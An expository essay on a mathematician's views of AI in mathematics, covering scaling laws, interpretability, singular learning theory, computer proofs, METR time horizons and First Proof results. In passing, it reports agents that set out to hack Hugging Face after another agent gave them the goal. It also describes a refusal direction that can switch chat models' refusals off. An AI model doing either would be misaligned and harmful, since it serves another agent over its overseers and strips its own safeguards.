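L(N, D) is the loss after training a model with N parameters on an amount D of data. L∞ is the entropy of the text, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by experiment.

If α were 1/3, halving the second term would take eight times as many parameters. The third term would stay the same, so more parameters alone can never bring the loss below L∞ + B·D^(−β). Training requires computation roughly proportional to N times D, so multiplying both by eight requires about 64 times as much. But a company can estimate the result before it pays for the large model, and Williamson thinks this explains much of the enormous investment in AI.

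The formula predicts a model's loss, but not which questions the model can answer. It also covers only pre-training, the first stage of training. Williamson describes a model at this stage as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, likely to produce insults, lies and nonsense about as often as they appear in its training text. Post-training turns the model into a useful assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Levine adds that for mathematics and programming, companies now also reward answers that a computer can check.

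### The missing word in a proof

Many people call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models repeat fragments of language according to probabilities. Williamson thinks this view comes from imagining the wrong kind of text. His first example is the short fable about a monkey called Genius that opens *Philosophy and Fun of Algebra*, Mary Everest Boole's 1909 introduction to algebra and logic for children. The fable gives so little context that a reader can only guess a missing word.

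Williamson's second example is a proof in Robin Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*, a textbook that he says caused him much suffering as a graduate student. The proof concerns a curve whose tangent lines all pass through one point A, which is infinitely far along the x-axis. The tangents at ordinary points are therefore parallel to that axis. Hartshorne projects the curve onto a line using planes through the z-axis. The projection is ramified, or folds over, wherever the tangent lies in such a plane. Among ordinary points, this happens exactly at those in the xz-plane. Hartshorne states this and then writes "but not at", and Williamson hides the next symbol.

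The symbol is A, a point at infinity that also lies in the xz-plane, but Hartshorne has chosen the axes so that the tangent there points out of the plane. The paragraph alone shows only that the symbol should name a point. Williamson says a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly 100 per cent sure which point it is.

He draws two conclusions. The first, that "One can encode arbitrary amounts of understanding in next token prediction", is plainly right. To continue the sentence "The smallest prime factor of 2,491 is" correctly, one has to find that 2,491 = 47 · 53. His second conclusion, that a system that predicts very well "necessarily has some sort of understanding", is harder to defend.

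A model could predict ordinary text extremely well without being able to follow proofs, because the loss is an average. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires following a proof, and that the model gives the right token probability 1/2 there when a careful reader would be certain. This adds only 1/10,000 of a bit to the average loss, which nobody would notice. Training may also never find the rule, as happened with parity and the Möbius function.

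A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In Williamson's example, the letter P stands for any point of the curve, so A is the only fixed point that the visible paragraph names. Someone could guess A without knowing any geometry. Levine describes a more serious case, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Testing it on more levels of the original kind would not have revealed the problem.

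### Form and meaning

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) object more fundamentally, arguing in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what somebody wants to communicate with it. Someone who had read a whole library in an unknown language, without pictures or translations, might know exactly which words go together and still not know that one of them refers to rain.

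This argument is weakest for mathematics, where much of what a reader needs is in the text. Definitions connect symbols with other symbols, and a computer can check a formal proof without information about what the symbols refer to. In Hartshorne's proof, the surrounding text determines the missing letter. A system could conceivably learn from form alone which statements follow from which, even if it never learned what a person pictures when reading about a tangent. That would be limited, but Williamson claims only "some sort" of understanding.

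The argument also applies only to systems that learn by predicting strings. A model that writes programs, runs them and receives a reward when they work has another source of information. So Bender and Koller may be right about a model that has only been pre-trained, but that would not settle the question for the models that mathematicians now use.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a later paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They recommend weighing environmental and financial costs before building larger models, and documenting training data carefully instead of collecting everything on the web. This advice could be sound even if Williamson is right about prediction, so his examples are not evidence against most of the paper.

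### What a network does when it adds

Researchers can also look at how a network makes its predictions. In an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which both Williamson and Levine cite, a small transformer learned to add modulo 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, few enough to memorise.

The network instead found a general method based on Fourier analysis. It treats each number as a position on a clock face with 113 hours and represents it by the cosine and sine of its angle. It then calculates the position of the sum using the formula cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it compares this position with every possible answer, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the right answer.

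On a single clock, an answer that is off by 1 still scores 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score. The network therefore combines several clocks that run at different speeds. On a clock that runs 50 times as fast, an answer that is off by 1 scores −0.94. Other wrong answers, such as those off by 52, score high on the fast clock, but they score −0.97 on the slow one. In the language of Williamson's field, each clock is a simple representation of the group of 113 rotations.

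Such a network at first gets only the sums in its training set right. Much later, and quite suddenly, it starts getting the others right too. The term "parrot" does not fit this network, because it adds numbers it has never seen together, using a method one can write down and prove correct. But the network was tiny and learned only addition, so we can conclude from it only that training on prediction can produce a general rule.

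The evidence from language models is less complete. In a sentence that begins "The keys on the table", the nearest noun is singular, but the next word should be "are". To see whether a model keeps track of this, researchers can look for a direction in its vectors that indicates a plural subject. Levine warns that finding such a direction does not prove that the model uses it, since the direction may only be correlated with the prediction. To find out, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the prediction changes. Andy Arditi and colleagues did this with refusals. In several publicly available chat models, they found a single direction that predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it switches refusal on or off.

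The research group Simplex (2025) has studied artificial data sources with hidden states. When the training data mix several sources, a good predictor has to infer from the text so far which source is active and what state it is in. This supports Williamson's idea that predicting a text requires information about what produced it, at least where the hidden states affect the next token.

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows what else would make his conclusion follow. Levine illustrates it with an agent choosing between two treatments. Treatment 1 can work only when a hidden condition is present, and treatment 2 only when it is absent. Experimenters make the condition present with probability α and tell the agent the value of α. If the agent switches treatments at α = 0.4, it is acting as if 0.4 times the first treatment's cure rate equals 0.6 times the second's, so that the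 first is one and a half times as effective when it can work.

Richens and Everitt prove that enough tests of this kind reveal a causal model of the relevant part of the world if the agent does nearly as well as possible in all of them. This condition is much stronger than a low average loss, because the agent has to keep succeeding when experimenters change its environment. The theorem does not establish whether the agent stores such a model internally.

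Williamson's "necessarily" is therefore too strong if "very good" means only a low loss on familiar text. Solving new problems is better evidence of understanding. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is an example, since no text contained the answer.

### What nobody can yet explain

Williamson wants mathematicians to study neural networks as well as use them, because basic questions remain open. One is why oversized networks often do well on unseen cases. Levine cites a result that a network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels, even random ones, for n points in d dimensions. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 120,784 parameters. The small digit network described earlier has 397,510, more than three times as many. Traditional statistics suggests that a network that large should do badly on new images, like a curve that bends wildly to pass through every data point.

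Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers a partial answer. If a network has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its loss is a² + b², less than 1 per cent of the possible settings have a loss of at most 0.01. If the loss is a²b², 33 per cent do, because one small parameter is enough. Real networks are more like the second case because many settings compute the same function.

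Bayesian learning averages over all settings, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Watanabe proved that as the data grow, the solutions with the most near-equivalents around them get most of the weight. These solutions also predict new cases best. But real networks learn by gradient descent, and nobody knows whether the result applies there. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study gradient descent directly in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, and offer an explanation of why many types of network first learn solutions that need few hidden units and only later learn more complicated ones.

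It is also unclear what happens inside a large transformer. Williamson compares the search for its parts to decompiling machine code. He made the same comparison for AlphaEvolve's program, though that program was written in Python, which is easier to read than machine code.

Scaling laws are the third mystery on Williamson's list. There are good theoretical models of them, but he thinks little is understood about where the laws come from or what the exponents α and β mean. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) suggests that performance improves predictably because the structures inside networks change predictably, and reports preliminary evidence for this. For a broader account, Williamson recommends the survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

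### Williamson's own work on networks

Williamson has contributed to this theory. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* (Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson, 2024) applies representation theory to networks with symmetry. In such a network, shifting the input picture shifts the output in the same way. For pictures of 10 × 10 pixels whose edges wrap around, a general matrix from pictures to pictures has 10,000 free entries, while one that respects shifts has 100.

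A representation theorist would break each layer into simple representations. For shifts around a circle, these are waves, and the decomposition is a Fourier series. A linear map that respects the symmetry cannot mix waves of different frequencies, but the non-linear step max(0, x) can, though only in one direction. When this step replaces the negative values of a wave that repeats twice around the circle with zero, the new pattern still repeats twice. It may therefore contain waves that repeat four or eight times, but never one that repeats once. Gibson and colleagues compare this to the overtones of a guitar string.

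Gibson and colleagues conclude that most of the complexity of these networks is at high frequencies, and that someone learning a low-frequency function can ignore much of the network. They also prove that normal subgroups, a basic concept of group theory, determine which simple representations can influence each other in this way. *Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups* (2026) takes up the same subject for continuous symmetries such as rotations. Gibson and colleagues hope their decomposition will help people interpret networks, but it requires a symmetry built into every layer and does not apply directly to language models.

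### Mathematicians and AI safety

Williamson thinks these questions also matter in practice. He considers it clear that broadly capable AI carries a significant safety risk, and writes that events in 2026 have confirmed that the dangers are real. Understanding the systems better could make them safer, and he thinks mathematicians can help.

Williamson had already tried to involve mathematicians in AI safety through a six-week programme he ran in Sydney with Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei in November and December 2025. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's announcement, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear way into the subject. The talks ranged from singular learning theory to the inner workings of language models, which Chris Olah of Anthropic discussed.

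Williamson does not say which events he has in mind. Levine, whose article he cites, discusses an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set out to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another AI agent had given them this goal. Investigators reconstructed what happened largely from the text the agents wrote while reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing such text, so investigators may need to read a model's vectors directly.

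Levine wants AI systems to be legible, steerable and cooperative. Roughly, people should be able to understand how a system represents concepts, change its behaviour predictably with simple interventions, and rely on it to interact well with humans and other AI systems. He offers eight open problems that require no experience in AI safety. One is whether the solutions that generalise best according to singular learning theory must use Fourier waves to add modulo p, starting with p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. Another is how likely a network is to learn "move right" in a one-dimensional version of the coin game if the coin is elsewhere in a small share of the training games. Nobody can answer this second question even for a network with two hidden neurons.

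These questions are precise but far removed from a language model with billions of parameters. Some of Levine's wider collection also began as about 200 pages of problems that one language model wrote in a night and another checked. The checking was thorough enough to uncover a gap in a published proof, and the proof's author corrected the hypothesis. It is not yet known whether solving such problems will make any system in use safer.

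Mathematicians disagree about how urgent this is. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports Xiaoyu He's argument that mathematicians have unusual influence because AI companies recruit from universities and many unsolved safety problems are mathematical. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) scorns warnings about extinction and describes superintelligence as a "cool doomsday scenario" for some who work on AI. He is more concerned with protecting mathematicians' unpublished ideas and the training of students. His criticism does not apply to Williamson's more modest claim that the risk is significant. Levine goes further than Williamson, writing that the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems until there is a sound science of AI.

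## Proofs without human understanding

Whether or not a machine understands its proofs, Williamson worries that people may not. His argument in the 2026 notes goes roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians pursue different goals, but understanding is an excellent approximation to what they want.
2. Understanding is hard to assess, so for centuries they have used proof as a stand-in for it.
3. This worked because the two went together. People rarely proved a theorem without understanding it, and colleagues distrusted any claimed insight that nobody could make rigorous.
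4. By Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.
5. Increasingly powerful systems will provide proofs without understanding.
6. Mathematicians must therefore change their incentives to reflect what they actually value.

Williamson quotes David Hilbert, who in 1900 connected rigour with "a universal philosophical necessity of our understanding". He thinks proof and understanding have become less closely tied over about the last fifty years, and his two main examples are older than today's language models.

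### Two proofs by computer

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Suppose some map needed five, and take the smallest such map. It cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours and then restore the country, since its three neighbours leave a colour free. Alfred Kempe dealt with four neighbours in 1879 by swapping two colours in part of the map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so only the case of five remained, but Kempe's argument for it was wrong.

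Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken settled the question in 1976 by studying groups of countries instead of single ones. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements and showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that a smallest counterexample could not contain it.

Many mathematicians were unhappy with this. The geometer William Thurston, whom Williamson quotes, thought that they had few doubts about the theorem or the proof, and that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for *human understanding* of a proof". Georges Gonthier's 2005 check of the whole proof, using software similar to Lean, supports his view. It left almost no room for doubt, but it did not give anyone a better idea of why four colours are enough.

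Williamson's other example is about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour all whole numbers red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. One could try making the multiples of 5 red and everything else blue. Every triple contains a multiple of 5, so none is entirely blue. But 15, 20 and 25 form a triple and are all red, so this colouring works only up to 24.

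Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that a cleverer colouring works up to 7,824 but no colouring works up to 7,825, so the answer is no. Anyone with a computer can check the colouring up to 7,824. For 7,825, the three researchers had to rule out more than 10^2,355 colourings. They split the problem into about a million cases by fixing the colours of certain numbers, and a program derived a contradiction in each case. The calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a 200-terabyte proof, which Williamson describes as trillions of lines. Reading a trillion lines at one line per second would take about 32,000 years.

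There may be no underlying idea in this proof that a person could understand, and no explanation for the number 7,825 that is much shorter than the calculation. Still, a mathematician would like to know why every colouring must eventually fail, and a long list of contradictions for two colours doesn't help predict what happens with three.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

In both of these proofs, people devised the strategy and a computer did the checking. In July 2026 a language model found a whole proof. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* (2026) credits the argument entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The model took just under an hour, with 64 subagents working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* (2026). The problem is probably older than 50 years. In *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding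 the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, Zhang (2026) estimates that it is at least 80 years old, based on a letter William Tutte wrote in 1987.

A bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect two points that were connected. The conjecture is that in every graph without a bridge, one can choose cycles, or closed loops of edges, so that each edge lies on exactly two of them. For the graph formed by the edges of a tetrahedron, the outlines of the four triangular faces work because every edge borders two faces. Face outlines work in much the same way for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, but many graphs cannot be drawn that way.

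The easiest version of the proof to follow is *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) by Sang-il Oum, a graph theorist at the Institute for Basic Science in South Korea. Like OpenAI, Oum starts by reducing the problem to graphs in which every point has exactly three edges. Each edge then gets a label of three bits, not all 0, so that the labels at every point add up to 000. Labels are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 100, 010 and 110 can meet at a point. François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick independently proved in the 1970s that such labels always exist.

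The key step replaces each label with a pair of three-bit strings. Oum begins by giving each edge the labels of the other two edges at the same point:

| Label of the edge | Pair it receives |
|---|---|
| 100 | 010 and 110 |
| 010 | 100 and 110 |
| 110 | 100 and 010 |

Every string in the right-hand column occurs on exactly two of the three edges. If this happens at every point of the graph, the edges that carry a given string form separate cycles. Each edge carries two strings and therefore lies on exactly two cycles, as the conjecture requires.

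In the tetrahedron, for example, opposite edges can have the same label, so that edges labelled 100, 010 and 110 meet at every corner. The string 100 then occurs on the four edges labelled 010 or 110, which form a loop through all four corners. The other two strings each give another such loop, and together the three loops use each of the six edges twice.

In most graphs, the two ends of an edge give it different pairs. For example, an edge labelled 100 might get the pair 010, 110 from the edges it meets at one end and 001, 101 from those at the other. Adding 011 to every string at the first end makes the pairs match. This shift is harmless at that point because equal strings stay equal. But each point has only one shift, which has to work for all three of its edges.

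Finding the shifts means solving a system of linear equations modulo 2. The system has a solution unless some of the equations add up to 0 = 1. If the unknowns cancel in some combination of the equations, the constants can be added up point by point, and a short calculation shows that each point contributes the number of its edges in the combination, modulo 2. Every edge has two ends, so the total is even and the equations add up to 0 = 0. The shifts therefore exist, which completes the proof.

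### How people came to understand the proof

OpenAI released the proof on 9 July. Oum gave a seminar talk about it on 16 July, according to the IBS Discrete Mathematics Group's *Sang-il Oum gave a talk at the Discrete Math Seminar* (2026). Geelen rewrote the argument that month in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026), mainly to clarify it for himself. He claims no new insights but thinks some people may find his version easier to read.

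Oum changed OpenAI's proof in two ways. He treats all three edges at every point alike when setting up the pairs, while OpenAI's proof singles out one of them. He also replaced an argument about dual vector spaces with a fact about matrices from a first course in linear algebra. He wanted a text that could be used to teach the proof to advanced undergraduates, and he assumes only two earlier theorems.

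In *The cycle double cover theorem*, a post on a blog for specialists, Carmesin confirms that the proof is correct. He reports several independent versions in Lean, including Krystal Guo's version of the core argument, one by himself and two colleagues, and one by OpenAI.

In this case, mathematicians soon came to understand the proof. An expert could lecture on it after a week, and a version for students existed within a month. Mathematicians did most of the work of understanding it after the model had finished, as Williamson's team had done with AlphaEvolve's hypercube program.

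Reading the proof taught them more than that the theorem is true. There are only eight strings of three bits, so the argument sorts the cycles into at most eight groups, with no two cycles in the same group sharing an edge. The 1980s conjecture that five groups are always enough is still open. Oum also lists problems that the method does not immediately solve, such as whether a simple graph with n points ever needs more than n − 1 cycles.

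Others began to build on the result in the same month. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026) cites both OpenAI's proof and Oum's exposition. *Graph Puzzles III.1* (2026), which also cites the proof, claims to settle a related conjecture by Gert Sabidussi.

This is only one case, however, and an unusually favourable one. The proof is two pages long, and graph theorists had known about the labels for half a century. The conjecture was also so famous that several experts dropped other work to study it. An obscure theorem would attract fewer volunteers. OpenAI's release in October contained hundreds of manuscripts, and if each one took an expert a week, that release alone would take one person more than a decade.

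### Explanations by machines and the value of a bare proof

One could object that AI can write the explanations too, and the cycle double cover case provides some evidence for this. OpenAI used Codex to write the paper, which is readable and includes a remark relating the pairs to the older idea of colouring the edges with three colours. Oum revised parts of his exposition with GPT-5.6.

In February, First Proof published its first ten questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Bessis quotes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), thought AI systems had probably solved six to eight of them. But he found many of the correct solutions very poorly written, and often could not identify their main ideas. People solving a problem frequently invent terms and objects that make the argument clearer, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead".

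Machines will probably get better at explaining their proofs, which would make the proofs easier to understand. But Thurston was talking about *human* understanding, and a mathematician has to work through even a perfectly explained argument before being able to use its ideas elsewhere. AI could therefore shorten the week that Oum needed, but he would still have to work through the argument himself.

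A different objection is that a proof nobody understands can still be useful. Lai, Yu and Zhang showed in 1994 that if certain graphs with three edges at each point have a cycle double cover, they also have one with at most n/2 cycles, where n is the number of points. The n/2 bound became a theorem for these graphs as soon as OpenAI's proof was known to be correct. Nobody had to understand the proof to draw this conclusion, and a Lean check would have been enough. By contrast, the limit of eight groups comes from the argument itself.

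Certainty also saves effort, since a reliable yes or no would have spared Williamson the days he lost on false statements. He can accept this objection without giving up his argument, because the usefulness of a bare proof is no reason for mathematicians to keep treating it as evidence that someone has understood the subject.

### What mathematics rewards

The weakest step in Williamson's argument may be the appeal to Goodhart's law. Mathematicians have long built their careers on proving hard theorems, so proof was already a target, yet by his own account it remained a good measure for centuries. Making it a target did not spoil it while people had to understand difficult proofs to produce them, but now they no longer have to.

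David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, makes this point more directly. He writes that solving a big conjecture used to be "a cryptographic proof that you had come up with a genuine conceptual innovation". In other words, solving one without new ideas was so hard that outsiders could trust a solution as evidence of them. Mathematicians created value by introducing concepts but got jobs only by proving theorems. This arrangement worked because the same people usually did both.

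Even then it worked imperfectly, as Bessis illustrates from his own career. The hard part of one of his favourite theorems was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the right definitions. After that, the statement and proof were straightforward. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to prove a classical conjecture about reflection groups, and that proof permanently raised his standing. He thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he did the work that earned him the credit.

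Expository work has had even lower status. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, who in his autobiography called it "work for second-rate minds". By that standard, Oum's paper would count for very little, although it probably did more than the original to spread understanding of the theorem.

Terence Tao calls absorbing a finished proof "proof digestion". Treating digestion as a job in its own right would make it easier to reward, because a department could hire and promote people for doing it well. The definitions that matter to Bessis are harder to reward because they come before the theorem, and it may take years to find out whether they were any good.

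Williamson does not say what the new incentives should be, only that the change will be painful. If understanding is hard to assess, as he assumes, any replacement will be difficult. If universities started counting expositions instead of theorems, mathematicians could have AI write the expositions too. A course, or a talk with audience questions, is harder to fake. But judging mathematicians this way takes their colleagues more time than reading a list of publications, and it depends more on personal impressions. Bessis concedes that Hardy's harsh code protected mathematics against nepotism.

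### The Leiden Declaration and the Royal Society letter

Williamson has signed the Leiden Declaration, the largest collective response so far. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,440 people.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) treats certainty and understanding as two separate benefits of proof. It raises the concern that mathematicians will choose questions because AI can handle them, and that the profession will reward the use of AI for its own sake. It also suggests that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. Such a rule would have made something like Oum's exposition a condition of publication, but it would not have given him more credit for writing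 it.

OpenAI's handling of the cycle double cover proof met some of the declaration's standards but not others. The company named the model it used and published the prompt in *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* (2026). But it timed the proof to the model's public release, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026), and the declaration warns against announcing results on market timelines. Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, as The Decoder reports. The declaration also reserves credit for people, so it is unclear who should get credit for a proof that the company attributes entirely to a model.

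In September 2026, forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about the danger that AI poses to humanity. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026) quotes their view that AI models now work at the level of the top human mathematicians in many parts of mathematics. They infer that the models are probably just as strong in areas such as cybersecurity and the development of biological weapons, and they ask the Society to tell government and the media that this is an emergency. The letter soon had almost 200 signatories.

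Green (2026) presented the *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* on Tao's blog. Tao supports the letter, but he explains there that his collaborations with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign it. Williamson is also a Fellow, and his work with DeepMind would probably have made him ineligible too.

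## How capable he expects the systems to become

Several mathematicians have told Williamson that they expect the AI companies to "give up on mathematics soon" and the subject to return to roughly what it has been for the last fifty years. In his 2026 notes, Williamson calls this "wishful thinking". He thinks "the most rational hypothesis" is that AI systems will continue to improve.

This forecast is cautious and gives no rate of progress, date or upper limit. It also only partly answers his colleagues, because a company could lose interest in mathematics while its models kept getting better at it. After all, a general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

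### His own record

Williamson is open about his misjudgements. He made no forecast about language models in 2023, and around 2024 he did not expect them to give useful answers. In early May 2026 he still thought that mathematicians would need persuading that the models were useful. By the time of the lecture in July, he could name three major open problems on which AI had made progress: the unit distance conjecture, the cycle double cover conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses.

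When Williamson was wrong about AI, he expected too little of it, so his present forecast does not come from a habit of overestimating it. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao predicted in 2023 that AI could become a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026. Tao's forecast is better because it has a date and so can turn out to be wrong, whereas almost any progress would confirm Williamson's.

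He says he is not more specific because nobody understands well why the models perform as they do, and so nobody can work out what they will be able to do next. He therefore relies on two sets of measurements.

### METR's time horizons

METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts its success rate at one half. If a model succeeds at nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any two-day tasks, its horizon is two hours, though it may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

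Williamson considers human time a critical measure because research mathematics is one of the slowest things people do. A mathematician may work on a problem on and off for decades.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, both from early 2026.

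The doubling time depends on the starting year. In METR's January table it is about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months, though for the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

Someone who works on a problem full-time for five years spends about 10,000 hours on it. Going from 16-hour tasks to 10,000-hour tasks requires a little over nine doublings, which would take about three years if each doubling takes four months, or about five and a half years if each takes seven. But this calculation extends the curve to tasks hundreds of times longer than those METR can measure reliably.

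METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. The estimate then depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Williamson uses the 8 May version of the chart, so it leaves out the models behind the summer and autumn results.

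METR's tasks also come mostly from software, where a program either passes its tests or fails. Williamson notes that mathematicians may work for years without clear feedback on whether they are going in the right direction. Lean can check a finished proof, but there is no similar test for whether a definition or a half-formed idea is promising.

### How First Proof works

Williamson's other evidence is First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on questions from their own research. They have already solved these questions but not published the solutions, so a system cannot look them up.

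The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted ten questions whose proofs ran to about five pages or less, encrypted the answers and gave everyone a week to solve them. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' earlier tests. The organisers did not verify how much human help the companies' systems had.

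In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. The proofs could now be up to eight pages long. Each system had one attempt at the ten problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions needed, major revisions needed, or rejected. The first two count as a pass.

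The third batch, in October, allowed proofs of up to twelve pages and deducted points for wrong answers, so that leaving a problem blank scored better than answering it wrongly. A pass now meant an average score of at least 0.5 for correctness. Most of the systems were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check the work.

| Batch | System | Main models | Passed, out of 10 |
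|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | – | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | – | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

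Some of the low scores need explaining. Timeouts corrupted some of Momus's runs. Anthropic's Siege left some problems blank, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). MerLean passed fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so a harness does not always help. Humanize was the only system built on a model that anyone can download.

First Proof (2026) says in its press release on the third batch that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in June. The editors' decisions in June imply a gain of three, but ProofCouncil would probably have solved one more problem in June if not for a fault in OpenAI's service.

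The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The comparison still supports Williamson's forecast. The permitted proofs became longer, and at least one system solved each problem in October, whereas three went unsolved in June. OpenAI's model alone cost $36 for all ten problems, down from $117. Williamson wrote his notes while the third batch was under way, so its results were a fair test of his forecast.

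### How human time compares with the results

The second batch also helps to judge how well METR's measure fits mathematics, because contributors had to estimate each problem's difficulty before the test. Six of them gave a time that can be compared with the results:

| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
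| Metric geometry | two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | two or three weeks, for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | four to five months | 2 of 3 |

How long a problem takes a human is a poor predictor of how the systems do on it. Larry Guth needed less than a full working week for the geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. Two mathematicians spent months on the lattice problem, and two systems solved it essentially without flaws. But those months included finding out what could be proved, while the systems were given a precise statement. Estimates of human time also depend on who is solving the problem. One referee thought that an expert who knew the recent literature could solve the computability problem in a few hours.

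Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz had proved how long a strip of paper must be, compared with its width, to form a Möbius band. He asked for a proof of a variant in which the paper may be stretched or squeezed. Three systems succeeded by adapting his published argument, and two of them did not cite it. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's papers that the paper does not contain, and then easily deduced the answer from it. But ProofCouncil solved the problem on stochastic equations with a new approach that impressed the referees.

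First Proof does not test how well a system can choose questions or build theories. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposals for measuring these abilities. Even a perfect score would therefore not settle Williamson's claim that people will still be needed to ask the right questions.

### Results announced after the lecture

Williamson's notes also list several major results from August and September. One is a group that is not sofic, which OpenAI announced in August. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes, and nobody had known whether every group is sofic. In the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a preprint that constructs a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Such a structure allows calculus with complex numbers there, as on an ordinary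 sphere. Williamson's source for the group is OpenAI's own announcement, and he describes the complex structures only as "possible". Neither result is strong evidence for his forecast without independent confirmation.

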